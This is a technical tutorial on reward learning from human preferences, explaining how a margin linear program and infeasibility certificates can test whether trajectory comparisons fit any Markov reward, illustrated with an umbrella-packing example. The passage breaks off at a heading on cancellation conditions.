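# Testing whether trajectory comparisons fit any Markov reward function

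## What a Markov reward claims about trajectory comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by acting and observing the results. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves it to another state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states and actions in a run, and a *segment* is a trajectory cut from a longer run. Usually a designer also supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to maximize the sum of these numbers.

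The sum of a trajectory's rewards is its *return*. Many practitioners shrink later rewards before adding them. They pick a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, count the first reward in full, multiply the next by γ, the one after by γ², and so on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 1, a reward adds its full value no matter when it arrives.

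A reward function and a discount factor together rank trajectories from highest return to lowest. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car. Safe driving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, so safe driving ranks first, staying parked second and crashing last.

Reward learning goes the other way, from rankings to rewards. It is used because some tasks are easy to judge but hard to put into numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. A neural network then learned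 a reward function that matched the answers, and the agent trained on that reward function. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

A *comparison* is a pair of trajectories with such an answer attached. The answer is the comparison's *label*, and the person who gives it is the *labeler*. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a set of preferences if the labeler prefers one segment to another whenever the first segment's rewards have the larger sum. The reward in that definition is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current observation and action. Some versions also let it depend on the next state.

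This is a substantive assumption about people, and researchers seldom check it in reward learning. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many reward-learning methods make it implicitly, because their reward models take a single transition as input and return a number. Training alone will not show that the assumption is false, because the fitting procedure searches for the reward that disagrees least with the labels and returns one whether or not any Markov reward could account for them.

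Whether a reward is Markov also depends on what the state contains. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the preceding four observations. That reward is Markov if the state includes all four observations, but history-dependent if it includes only the latest one. Any conclusion about the Markov assumption therefore applies to a particular description of the state.

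### Trajectories as lists of visits

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) represents a trajectory as a vector that counts how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair. With ten states and four actions, the vector has 40 entries. The Markov reward function is a vector of the same length, and the undiscounted return is the dot product of the two, which is the sum of each count multiplied by its matching reward.

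Discounting changes only the weight of each visit. A visit at step t (counting from zero) contributes γᵗ instead of 1 (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*). Lang and Forré count transitions, which include the next state, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a trajectory visits pair p, then q, then p again. Without discounting, its *visit vector* is 2 for p and 1 for q. With γ = 0.9, it is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for p and 0.9 for q. If the reward is 3 for p and −1 for q, the return is 1.81 × 3 − 0.9 = 4.53, the same as adding up the discounted rewards step by step.

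Each comparison can be written as a single inequality. The *difference vector* d is the visit vector of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, and a reward vector r is consistent with the label exactly when r · d > 0. Two trajectories with the same visit vector have the same return under every Markov reward at that discount, even if they looked very different to the labeler, so no such reward is consistent with a strict preference between them.

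The Markov assumption is restrictive because visits are the only features, not because it uses a dot product. Under this assumption, a trajectory's worth may depend on how often each pair occurs (and, with discounting, when), but not on which pairs occur together. Lang and Forré use the same product, but their features can be anything about a trajectory that the human cares about, and they do not assume that the human's valuation splits into rewards per step. With a separate feature for each trajectory, a dot product can reproduce any ranking.

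Many reward vectors give the same ranking. Doubling every reward changes no comparison, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if the two trajectories have equal length. The test therefore only checks whether at least one reward vector satisfies all the inequalities, without having to find the labeler's "true" reward.

### Orderings that no Markov reward produces

Sometimes no Markov reward function fits a set of trajectory comparisons. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can convey to an agent. They considered three ways to specify a task: a designer might name a set of acceptable policies, order policies from better to worse, or order trajectories of a given length from a common start state. Both orderings may be partial, so the designer can leave some pairs unranked. Ordering trajectories allows for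 tasks such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer subgoal within twenty. Comparison data are closest to these trajectory orderings.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some environments contain tasks of that kind that no Markov reward can express. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

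One example is the instruction "always move the same direction" in a grid world whose state is the agent's position. Four policies obey it: always left, always right, always up, and always down. No Markov reward gives these four a strictly higher value than all other policies. The position does not record the agent's previous direction, so a Markov reward cannot penalize turning.

The other main example resembles XOR ("one or the other but not both"). There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat an action optimal, because the best action in one state cannot depend on what the agent does in the other.

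The version for trajectories is small enough to work through by hand, and it is the running example from here on. An agent acts in state s0 and then in state s1, choosing action a or b each time, so the four possible trajectories are aa, ab, ba and bb. The labeler prefers both ab and ba to both aa and bb. For example, suppose a robot is packing for a traveller who wants exactly one umbrella, in either bag. The robot packs the suitcase in s0 and the hand luggage in s1. Action a puts an umbrella in the bag, and action b does not. Having two umbrellas is a nuisance, and having none is worse.

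Nobody would call this traveller irrational, and yet no Markov reward fits. The trajectories ab and aa begin with the same step, so preferring ab means that b earns more than a in s1. The trajectories ba and bb also share their first step, and preferring ba means that a earns more than b in s1. Both cannot hold. In visit vectors, with entries in the order (s0, a), (s0, b), (s1, a), (s1, b), the calculation is:

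- ab minus aa = (0, 0, −γ, γ)
- ba minus bb = (0, 0, γ, −γ)

Each difference vector is the negative of the other, so no reward vector can have a positive dot product with both. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the contradiction remains for any positive γ, and when γ is zero both differences are zero, which produces ties where the labeler has strict preferences. Abel and colleagues use the XOR pattern to prove that for some tasks no choice of discount factor helps.

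A reward that can depend on the past avoids this problem because it can be 1 at the second step if the action differs from the first action, and 0 otherwise. A Markov reward over a richer state also avoids it. If s1 is split into two states, "umbrella already packed" and "no umbrella yet", a fixed reward for each state and action is enough. Abel and colleagues raise this complication when they discuss history-based rewards, and they choose to hold the state space fixed.

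The theorem establishes that some sets of trajectory comparisons fit no Markov reward, but the experiments by Abel and colleagues don't measure how often this happens with real comparisons. They tested only sets of acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets in small environments, which by default had four states and three actions, and computed the share that some Markov reward could express. That share was below one in nearly all settings, and it fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They expect the lessons to carry over to orderings, but a random set of policies is not a sample of what people want, and no human compared any trajectories.

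### Four nested hypotheses

The meaning of "no Markov reward fits" depends on which class of rewards is considered. Four classes matter for trajectory data, and each contains the ones below it in the table. The third column gives the free parameters in an environment with ten states, four actions, ten steps, a single start state and no randomness. The preferences in the last column are toy examples, not findings.

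| Class | What the reward at a step may depend on | Free quantities | Preferences that no member fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trajectory utility | Everything up to and including that step | About a million, one per action sequence | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Time-varying reward | State, action and step number | 400 | The running example |
| Fixed reward, with a discount | State and action | 41, counting γ | In a single state: ab over bb, and ab over aa |
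| Fixed reward, no discount | State and action | 40 | In a single state: ab over ba |

A *trajectory utility* assigns a number to each whole trajectory, and that number need not be a sum of per-step rewards. With a time-varying reward, it is such a sum, and the same action in the same state can earn more at step 2 than at step 7. A fixed reward with a discount is the special case where the reward at step t is γᵗ times a constant for each state and action. Setting γ = 1 gives the narrowest of these classes.

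Each example in the last column fits the class one row up. In an environment with just one state, an undiscounted reward gives ab and ba the same sum, so it can't represent a labeler who prefers ab. Any discount strictly between 0 and 1 can, if a has the higher reward, because earlier rewards count more. No discount can represent a labeler who wants a at the first step and b at the second, because a fixed reward would have to rank a above b and b above a. A time-varying reward can represent that preference. In the running example even time-varying rewards fail, because the agent is always in s0 at the first step and in s1 at the second, so the step number adds no information to the state.

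If no time-varying reward fits a set of labels, no fixed reward fits them at any discount either, because the time-varying class includes all of those rewards. But ruling out a narrower class does not rule out the broader one. Christiano and colleagues, for example, left discounting out of their formula, which they note amounts to treating the labeler as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. If a test of only that class finds a misfit, the reason may simply be that the labeler prefers rewards sooner.

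The nesting also assumes that γ is free. If the tester fixes γ below 1, a rejection does not rule out a reward with γ = 1. For example, a labeler in the one-state environment might prefer aaa to bbb and baa to abb. Any reward that is higher for a than for b fits both preferences when γ = 1, but no reward fits them when γ = 0.5, because the first step then has more weight than the other two combined.

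At the top of the table stands the class that people usually have in mind when they propose to drop the Markov assumption. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how little it excludes. Given any utility u, let the reward for a step be the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with that step added. Summed over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history, which is the same for all trajectories. So a *history-dependent reward* can reproduce any trajectory utility whatever. (With a discount one only has to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ.)

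A history-dependent reward can fit any finite set of strict preferences unless the set contains a cycle, such as a labeler preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of numbers puts A above B, B above C and C above A. If there is no cycle, we can rank the trajectories so that each preferred one is above its rival, then number them in that order. Cycles are therefore a poor argument for a history-dependent reward, because they rule it out along with every Markov reward. The running example has no cycle, which is why it is evidence for dependence on history in particular.

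The widest class fits nearly everything, but estimating its million free values takes far more data than estimating 40 (see the third column of the table). It is also hard to optimise. Subramani and colleagues compared which orderings of policies can be expressed by 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards and arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers. They describe unrestricted functions of trajectories as generally intractable to optimise. It is therefore worth checking whether the data rule out every Markov reward before giving up the Markov assumption.

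### Labels that contain errors

So far we have assumed that every label reflects the labeler's preferences, but real labelers misclick, lose attention, and waver when two clips are about equally good. Reward learning models these errors with a *choice rule*, a function that maps the difference in utility between two trajectories to the probability that the labeler chooses the first. Novoseller and colleagues require that this probability never decrease as the difference grows, and that it equal one half when the difference is zero. For a labeler who makes no errors, the choice rule is a step function, which gives the better trajectory a probability of one however small the difference.

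The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry* rule, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons and which closely resembles the Elo rating of chess players. With returns G₁ and G₂, the probability of preferring trajectory 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

A difference in return of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The logarithm of the odds equals the difference in return. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with this rule, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the common choice for agents that learn from a fixed dataset of trajectories and human preferences.

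The Bradley-Terry rule is an assumption about labelers, separate from the assumption about rewards, and there are reasons to doubt it. Under the rule, labelers almost never make errors when one trajectory is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic and assumed that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time, so even the most obvious comparison is labeled correctly only 95% of the time. Return may also be the wrong input to the rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which differences in regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best the agent could have done, predicted human labels better than differences in summed reward. A labeler who judges by regret might have a Markov reward in mind and still give answers that no sum of rewards matches.

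Once labels can be wrong, whether some reward fits them exactly is a different question from whether some reward, together with a choice rule, could plausibly have produced them. Suppose ten labelers compare the same two clips and seven prefer the left one. No reward fits all ten labels, because they contain the shortest possible cycle, left over right and right over left. But Bradley-Terry can explain the seven-to-three split if the left clip's return is about 0.85 higher.

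In the running example, suppose the labeler judges each of the four comparisons once and gives the expected answers: ab over aa, ab over bb, ba over aa, and ba over bb. No Markov reward fits all four exactly, but noisy choices based on one could still produce them. The differences in return for "ab over aa" and "ba over bb" are equal and opposite, so if one answer has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, the chance of getting both is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The same holds for the other two comparisons, so the probability of all four answers under a Markov reward is at most 1/16. It equals 1/16 when all four trajectories have the same return. This bound holds for Bradley-Terry and any other choice rule in which the probabilities of the two possible answers depend only on the difference in return and sum to one.

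One chance in sixteen is not unusual, so four labels like these would be weak grounds for abandoning Markov rewards. If ten labelers independently give the same four answers, the bound drops to (1/16)¹⁰, or about one in a trillion. No Markov reward fits the labels exactly in either case, but error is a believable explanation for the four labels and not for the forty.

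## The linear-programming check for error-free labels

Suppose the labeler makes no errors, the discount factor is known, and the environment has a finite number of states and actions. Then *linear programming* can determine whether a single reward vector r satisfies r · d > 0 for every comparison. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves programs with many thousands of unknowns.

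### The margin program

The constraints in a linear program can say "at least", "at most" or "equals", but not "strictly greater than". Weakening r · d > 0 to r · d ≥ 0 would make the test worthless, because a reward of zero for every state and action satisfies the weaker condition no matter what the labels are. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, call rewards like this degenerate. The solution is to add one more unknown, the *margin* m, and make it as large as possible:

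maximize m

subject to r · dᵢ ≥ m for every comparison i,

and −1 ≤ r(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s and action a.

The whole test then has four steps:

1. Fix the description of the state and the discount factor, and compute the visit vector of every trajectory.
2. Compute the difference vector of each comparison.
3. Solve the program above.
4. If the largest m is positive, accept: the solver has also found a reward that fits every label. If it is zero, no Markov reward fits at this discount.

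The largest m is never negative, because the all-zero reward achieves m = 0. The bounds on the reward don't rule out any ranking, because any reward vector can be scaled down to lie between −1 and 1 without changing how it ranks trajectories. Without the bounds, m would have no maximum whenever some reward fits, because doubling the reward doubles the margin.

Take the umbrella-packing robot with γ = 0.9 and only two comparisons, ab over aa and ba over aa. The constraints are

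0.9 × [r(s1, b) − r(s1, a)] ≥ m and r(s0, b) − r(s0, a) ≥ m.

The best choice sets the reward to 1 for b and −1 for a in both states, which gives a margin of 1.8, so the test accepts. This reward ranks bb highest, but no comparison involves bb yet. Adding a preference for ba over bb introduces the constraint 0.9 × [r(s1, a) − r(s1, b)] ≥ m. Summing this and the first constraint gives 0 ≥ 2m, so the margin drops to zero and the test rejects.

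Abel and colleagues use programs of this kind to prove their polynomial-time result (running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Their algorithm for sets of acceptable policies computes each policy's expected discounted visits, then compares the acceptable policies with a "fringe" of unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Trajectories are easier because their visits are already recorded, so each ranked pair gives one inequality directly. Two details in the paper matter for implementation. The inequality printed for trajectories points the wrong way, though the pseudocode for policies has it right, and that pseudocode puts no bounds on the rewards.

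The speed depends on letting rewards take any real value. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards must be either 0 or 1, deciding whether one fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also extend the method to several environments with the same states and actions by putting all the constraints into one program. Testing each environment separately is not enough, because each may need a different reward. In their example, the agent should take action 1 in state s1 and action 2 in state s2. In one environment these actions take the agent to s1 and keep it there, and in the other they take it to s2. A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour s1 in one environment and s2 in the other.

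*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to exist for a set of acceptable policies, but it gives no algorithm for checking them. It leaves preferences over trajectories to future work.

Kim and colleagues apply linear constraints directly to comparison data. They also bound rewards between −1 and 1, but they let the rejected trajectory's return exceed the preferred one's by up to a chosen slack. To set the slack, they suggest starting with a large value and lowering it until only trivial rewards, or none, remain. Solving the margin program once gives the endpoint of that search, because the smallest workable slack is −m.

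In their simulations, Kim and colleagues used ten states, two actions and labels that always favoured the trajectory with the higher return. They measured error by how far the best behaviour under the learned reward differed from the best behaviour under the true one. As the number of comparisons grew, the error of their linear program fell quickly, while that of a rival method that assumed Bradley-Terry labels fell more slowly. The simulations support using linear programming to learn from error-free labels. They don't show how well it tests the Markov assumption, because a Markov reward generated all the labels.

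### Ties

If a labeler says that two trajectories are equally good, the program can include the tie as an equation, r · d = 0. Abel and colleagues also allow ties in their trajectory orderings. If the labeler says that the trajectories cannot be compared, the tester should leave the pair out.

Equations are much harder to satisfy than inequalities. Suppose a labeler of the packing robot rates aa, ab and ba as equally good and prefers aa to bb. Because aa ties with ab, a and b must earn the same reward in s1, and because aa ties with ba, they must also earn the same reward in s0. Then bb must have the same return as aa, so no Markov reward fits the labels. But if the labeler says only that each of the three is better than bb, any reward that favours a in both states fits. Abel and colleagues use the policy version of this example to show that sometimes a Markov reward can make every acceptable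 policy better than every unacceptable one, but none can do so while also making the acceptable policies equally good.

People often call two clips equal when they mean "about equal". A tester who finds a misfit should therefore solve the linear program again without the ties. If the misfit disappears, it depended on treating those ties as exact equalities.

### Rounding errors and problem size

In exact arithmetic, m is either zero or positive, but solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. The commercial solver Gurobi counts a constraint as satisfied if the violation is within a set tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default (Gurobi, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*). Users can lower it to 10⁻⁹ (Gurobi, *FeasibilityTol*). The open-source solver HiGHS uses 10⁻⁷ by default (HiGHS, *List of options*).

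Solver tolerance matters because the test depends on whether the margin m is exactly zero. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a solver can accept the all-zero reward with m = 10⁻⁶, since that violates each constraint by only 10⁻⁶. A reported margin of about that size is therefore not evidence that a reward fits.

Discounting can also make a real margin look like rounding error. Suppose two trajectories differ only at step 150 and γ = 0.9. The entries of their difference vector are about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in size, so the margin can't exceed 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is below Gurobi's default tolerance. Rescaling each difference vector so that its largest entry is 1 fixes this. It doesn't change the sign of any dot product, so the test's result stays the same, but the margin for this comparison can now be as large as 2.

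HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* warns that some of its solvers, particularly PDLP, can misleadingly report an optimal solution unless a further step converts their answer into a corner solution of the program. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, is safer when m is close to zero.

If doubt remains, exact arithmetic can settle it. When γ is written as a fraction such as 99/100, every entry of every difference vector is also a fraction. The tester can round the solver's reward vector to fractions and recompute each dot product exactly. If all the dot products are positive, the reward fits. Some programs also solve the whole problem exactly. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019) describes the most successful of these as hybrids that use fast rounded arithmetic for most of the computation and exact arithmetic for critical decisions or for checking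 the final answer.

The program's size is rarely an obstacle in small environments. With ten states and four actions, it has 41 unknowns (40 rewards and the margin) and one constraint per comparison. At least half of the reward coefficients in each constraint are zero, because two ten-step trajectories visit at most 20 different state-action pairs. The tester can also delete the reward for any pair that no trajectory visits, because the comparisons don't constrain it.

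### Why every failure comes with a proof

If no Markov reward fits, there is always a short calculation that proves it. The result behind this is a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873, and Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, sets it out among many related results. For any finite list of difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- There is a reward vector r with r · dᵢ > 0 for every i.
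- There are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ = 0.

The weights in the second statement are an *infeasibility certificate*.

The two statements can't both be true. If they were, the dot product of r with the weighted sum would be 0, because the sum is the zero vector. But the dot product would also equal w₁(r · d₁) + … + wₙ(r · dₙ), which is greater than 0 because every r · dᵢ is positive, no weight is negative and at least one weight is positive.

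It is harder to show that one of the statements must be true, but there is a short geometric argument. Treated as points in space, the difference vectors have a set of weighted averages. In two dimensions, this set is the polygon enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. If the set contains the origin, some weighted average of the difference vectors is zero, and its weights are a certificate.

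If the set doesn't contain the origin, let r be the point in the set closest to the origin. The line segment from r to any dᵢ stays inside the set, so moving along it can't bring us closer to the origin. This requires r · (dᵢ − r) ≥ 0, and therefore r · dᵢ ≥ r · r > 0, so r is a reward vector that fits every comparison.

*A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) proves a more general theorem using only algebra. The proof first scales up the unknowns until each strict inequality holds with a gap of at least 1. It then removes the unknowns one at a time, pairing every inequality that gives an upper limit on an unknown with every inequality that gives a lower limit, until only numbers are left. If the original system had no solution, one of the remaining inequalities is false, and retracing the steps that led to it gives the weights.

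In the running example, the scaled inequalities for "ab over aa" and "ba over bb" are

γ[r(s1, b) − r(s1, a)] ≥ 1 and γ[r(s1, a) − r(s1, b)] ≥ 1.

Adding them removes both unknowns and leaves 0 ≥ 2. Each inequality entered the sum once, so the certificate gives each comparison a weight of 1. Ball points out that the number of inequalities grows at each step, which makes elimination a poor method for large problems.

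Every linear program has a companion, called its *dual*, and most solvers solve both at once, so the tester doesn't have to search for a certificate separately. In the dual of the margin program, the solver chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of the difference vectors as small as possible, measured by the total of the absolute values of its entries. This minimum equals the largest possible margin. When that margin is zero, the weighted sum is the zero vector and the weights are a certificate.

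Ties fit into the same framework. Border gives a version of the theorem, due to Theodore Motzkin, that covers strict preferences and equations together. Weights on ties may be positive or negative, but at least one strict preference must have a positive weight. In the example with three equally good trajectories, the certificate gives weight 1 to "aa over bb" and to each tie, with the ties written as ab minus aa and ba minus aa:

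(1, −1, γ, −γ) + (0, 0, −γ, γ) + (−1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0, 0).

### Reading a certificate

A certificate shows which comparisons conflict, whereas the algorithm of Abel and colleagues indicates only that no reward exists.

Border also gives a version of the theorem for fractions, in which the weights can be whole numbers. If we take as many copies of each comparison as its weight, then put the preferred trajectories in one pile and the rejected trajectories in another, the two piles contain exactly the same visits. Any Markov reward must therefore give them the same total return, but the labels require the preferred pile to have the higher total.

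For "ab over aa" and "ba over bb", the preferred pile contains ab and ba, and the rejected pile contains aa and bb. In each pile, the robot takes a once and b once in s0, and does the same in s1. The piles differ only in which actions occur together. The certificate also suggests that the state is missing the action taken in s0, since whether a or b is better in s1 depends on that action.

The weights in a certificate need not be equal. In an environment with a single state and no discounting, suppose a labeler prefers aab to abb, and bbb to aab. The first preference requires a to earn more reward than b, and the second requires the opposite. If we list the count of a before the count of b, the difference vectors are (1, −1) and (−2, 2), so the certificate gives the first comparison a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. With these weights, the preferred trajectories contain four a's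 and five b's in total, and so do the rejected ones.

Sometimes the piles contain the same trajectories, not just the same visits. The labels then contain a cycle, which rules out history-dependent rewards too. Checking for cycles before running the linear program is useful because a solver may return a different certificate even when the data contain a cycle. Measurement theorists state the idea of matching piles as *cancellation axioms*.

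A certificate often contains only a few comparisons. All four comparisons in the running example form a certificate with equal weights, but it merges two separate conflicts, one between "ab over aa" and "ba over bb" and one between "ab over bb" and "ba over aa". A certificate from a corner solution of the dual avoids such mergers. If any one comparison is removed from it, some Markov reward fits the rest. It also contains at most one more comparison than the *effective dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the reward can adjust to the data. With 40 free rewards, it contains at most 41 comparisons, even if the dataset has a million.

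Solvers can also search for such lists directly. GAMS, a modelling system that runs HiGHS, has a documented option for finding an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, a set of conflicting constraints that stops conflicting if any one of them is removed. To use it, the tester replaces the margin with the requirement that r · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison and leaves the rewards unbounded, so that a misfit makes the program infeasible. The resulting list may not be the shortest, and the data may contain other conflicts.

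### When the discount is unknown

So far we have assumed that the discount factor γ is given, and Abel and colleagues also treat it as part of the environment. With human labelers, it is unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the discount used in learning can be inferred or set by hand, and sets it to 1 in most of the paper. If γ is unknown, the return contains products of unknowns, such as γ² times a reward, so the problem is no longer linear.

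Fixing γ too low can cause a false rejection, as the earlier one-state example showed, and fixing it too high can do the same. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with rewards x and y that depend only on the state, and write g for the discount. A labeler prefers AAA to BBB and ABB to BAA. The first preference requires

(x − y)(1 + g + g²) > 0,

so x must be greater than y. The second requires

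x + gy + g²y > y + gx + g²x, or (x − y)(1 − g − g²) > 0.

Since x − y is positive, 1 − g − g² must also be positive, so g must be below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At g = 0.5, rewards of x = 1 and y = 0 work: AAA beats BBB by 1.75 to 0, and ABB beats BAA by 1 to 0.75. At g = 0.99, 1 − g − g² is about −0.97, and the test rejects the labels. A tester who had fixed the discount at 0.99 would wrongly report that no Markov reward exists, when the labeler just cares more about the first step than about the next two combined.

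The obvious remedy is to run the program for many values of γ. A grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 takes 101 runs, which is cheap for a program of this size. If any run accepts, a fixed Markov reward fits the data. If every run rejects, a discount between two grid points might still work. For example, suppose that the labeler prefers AAA to BBB and BAAABBB to ABBBAAA. The second preference requires

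(x − y)(−1 + g + g² + g³ − g⁴ − g⁵ − g⁶) > 0,

and with x greater than y this holds only for g between about 0.682 and 0.755. A tester who tried only the popular values 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss it, and longer trajectories can leave narrower gaps.

A better first step is to test the broader class of time-varying rewards. These rewards can include the discount, so the program is linear again. The tester needs the grid only if a time-varying reward fits. None fits in the running example, but one does in the example with AAA and ABB, because the reward can make A much better than B at the first step and slightly worse afterwards.

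A time-varying reward also covers labelers whose discounting doesn't follow powers of γ. A common example is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the reward at step t by 1/(1 + t). The condition for preferring ABB to BAA then becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 > 0, which is true, so a hyperbolic discounter who likes A better than B would give both answers. The program is also linear for any particular discount function once the tester has chosen it.

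With hyperbolic discounting, a preference between segments cut from longer runs can reverse depending on whether the labeler counts time from the start of the run or the start of the segment. With ordinary discounting, this choice doesn't matter if both segments start at the same step, because it multiplies both returns by the same power of γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an example of a reversal under hyperbolic discounting, in which exercising has a reward of −16, enjoying the result has 30, and going home has 0. If exercise starts now and enjoyment follows a step later, the total is −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. If both come one step later, the total is −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so exercising is better.

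When a grid search succeeds, it often succeeds at many discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies a related problem where the data are demonstrations by several experts with unknown discounts. In a toy environment with two experts, the researchers searched a grid of discounts in steps of 0.01 and found rewards that reproduced the experts' policies for a large set of discounts. About 40% of these rewards did not generalize well to new tasks. So a discount that passes the test may not be the labeler's own, and a reward that fits may be a poor one to train on.

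Economists face the same problem when they test whether households discount the future at a constant rate. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tests this on consumption data and rejects constant discounting if the average quarterly discount factor is 0.995 (p = 0.015), but not if it is 0.996 (p = 0.403).

Purchase data can be tested without choosing a discount factor. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) presents an axiom that a set of purchases satisfies if and only if some discount factor and utility function explain it. But the axiom relies on prices, which trajectory comparisons don't have.

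### Linear features and neural networks

A table with one reward per state-action pair is impractical when there are too many states to list. A common alternative is to describe each step by a few *features*, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, takes this approach. The margin program stays nearly the same, with each trajectory's discounted feature totals replacing its visit vector and the feature weights replacing the rewards as the unknowns. Kim and colleagues note that their program also stays linear with such rewards, and that the amount of computation then depends on the number of parameters instead of the number of states and actions.

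A rejection rules out only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, so another Markov reward may still fit. Suppose that speed is the only feature and that a labeler compares clips of equal length in which a robot moves at a constant speed of 1, 2 or 3. If the labeler prefers speed 2 to both of the others, the test rejects, because no multiple of speed can rank 2 above both 1 and 3. But a Markov reward can give 2 the highest value, and adding the square of speed as a second feature is enough to make the test accept.

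The certificate can distinguish the two cases. In the speed example, the preferred pile contains two clips at speed 2, and the rejected pile contains one at speed 1 and one at speed 3, so the piles match in total speed but not in visits. If the piles in a certificate match in visits as well, no Markov reward of any form fits. If they don't, the tester should add features or, if feasible, run the test with a full table of rewards.

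An acceptance also needs checking, because some features describe more than one step. APReL lets users design features of a whole trajectory, and these may treat the same state differently at different times. A feature such as "packed exactly one umbrella" would let the program fit the running example perfectly, but the resulting reward would not be Markov.

Most large-scale reward learning uses neural networks, whose rewards depend on the parameters in a complicated way, so the constraints on those parameters are neither linear nor convex. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error on the labels, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best values. Kim and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

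If a network that takes only the current state and action as input learns to rank every comparison correctly, then a Markov reward fits the labels. Anyone can verify this by checking that the network's outputs on the visited state-action pairs satisfy all the inequalities. But if training stops with 3% of the comparisons still wrong, the result doesn't show whether a Markov reward fits. The network may be too small, training may have ended too early or become stuck, or a penalty on large parameters may have kept the network from fitting the last few labels.

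A certificate from the full table of rewards avoids this uncertainty because it applies to every network whose only inputs are the current state and action. Whatever its parameters, such a network assigns one number to each state-action pair, so it is equivalent to a table. In the running example, a Markov reward can satisfy only one comparison in each of the two conflicting pairs, so such a network can satisfy at most two of the four comparisons, however much it is trained.

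The check works only if the same states and actions appear in different trajectories. Video frames rarely repeat exactly. If every clip contains a frame that appears in no other clip, a reward table can set each clip's return independently by adjusting that frame's reward, so it can fit any labels that contain no cycle. The Afriat linear program, which tests whether any utility function explains a consumer's purchases, has a similar problem. In the random model of *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), the probability that a fixed number of purchases passes the test approaches 1 as the number of goods grows.

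A possible compromise for video is to train a network, freeze all but its last layer, and use the outputs of the frozen part as features in the margin program. If the last layer takes a weighted sum of these features, the program can determine exactly whether any choice of weights fits the labels. A rejection would apply only to those features, since a network with different earlier layers might fit the labels.

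## Preference axioms behind the check, and queries that test them

The linear program checks a whole dataset at once but doesn't show which comparisons to collect. *Axioms*, which are conditions on a labeler's preferences that don't mention rewards, help with this because each one suggests questions that could reveal that no Markov reward function fits the preferences. Some axioms concern ordinary comparisons between trajectories, and a finite dataset can violate them. Others concern gambles, such as a coin toss between two trajectories. Testing these requires a different kind of question, but they specify the form of the reward more exactly.

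### Cancellation conditions

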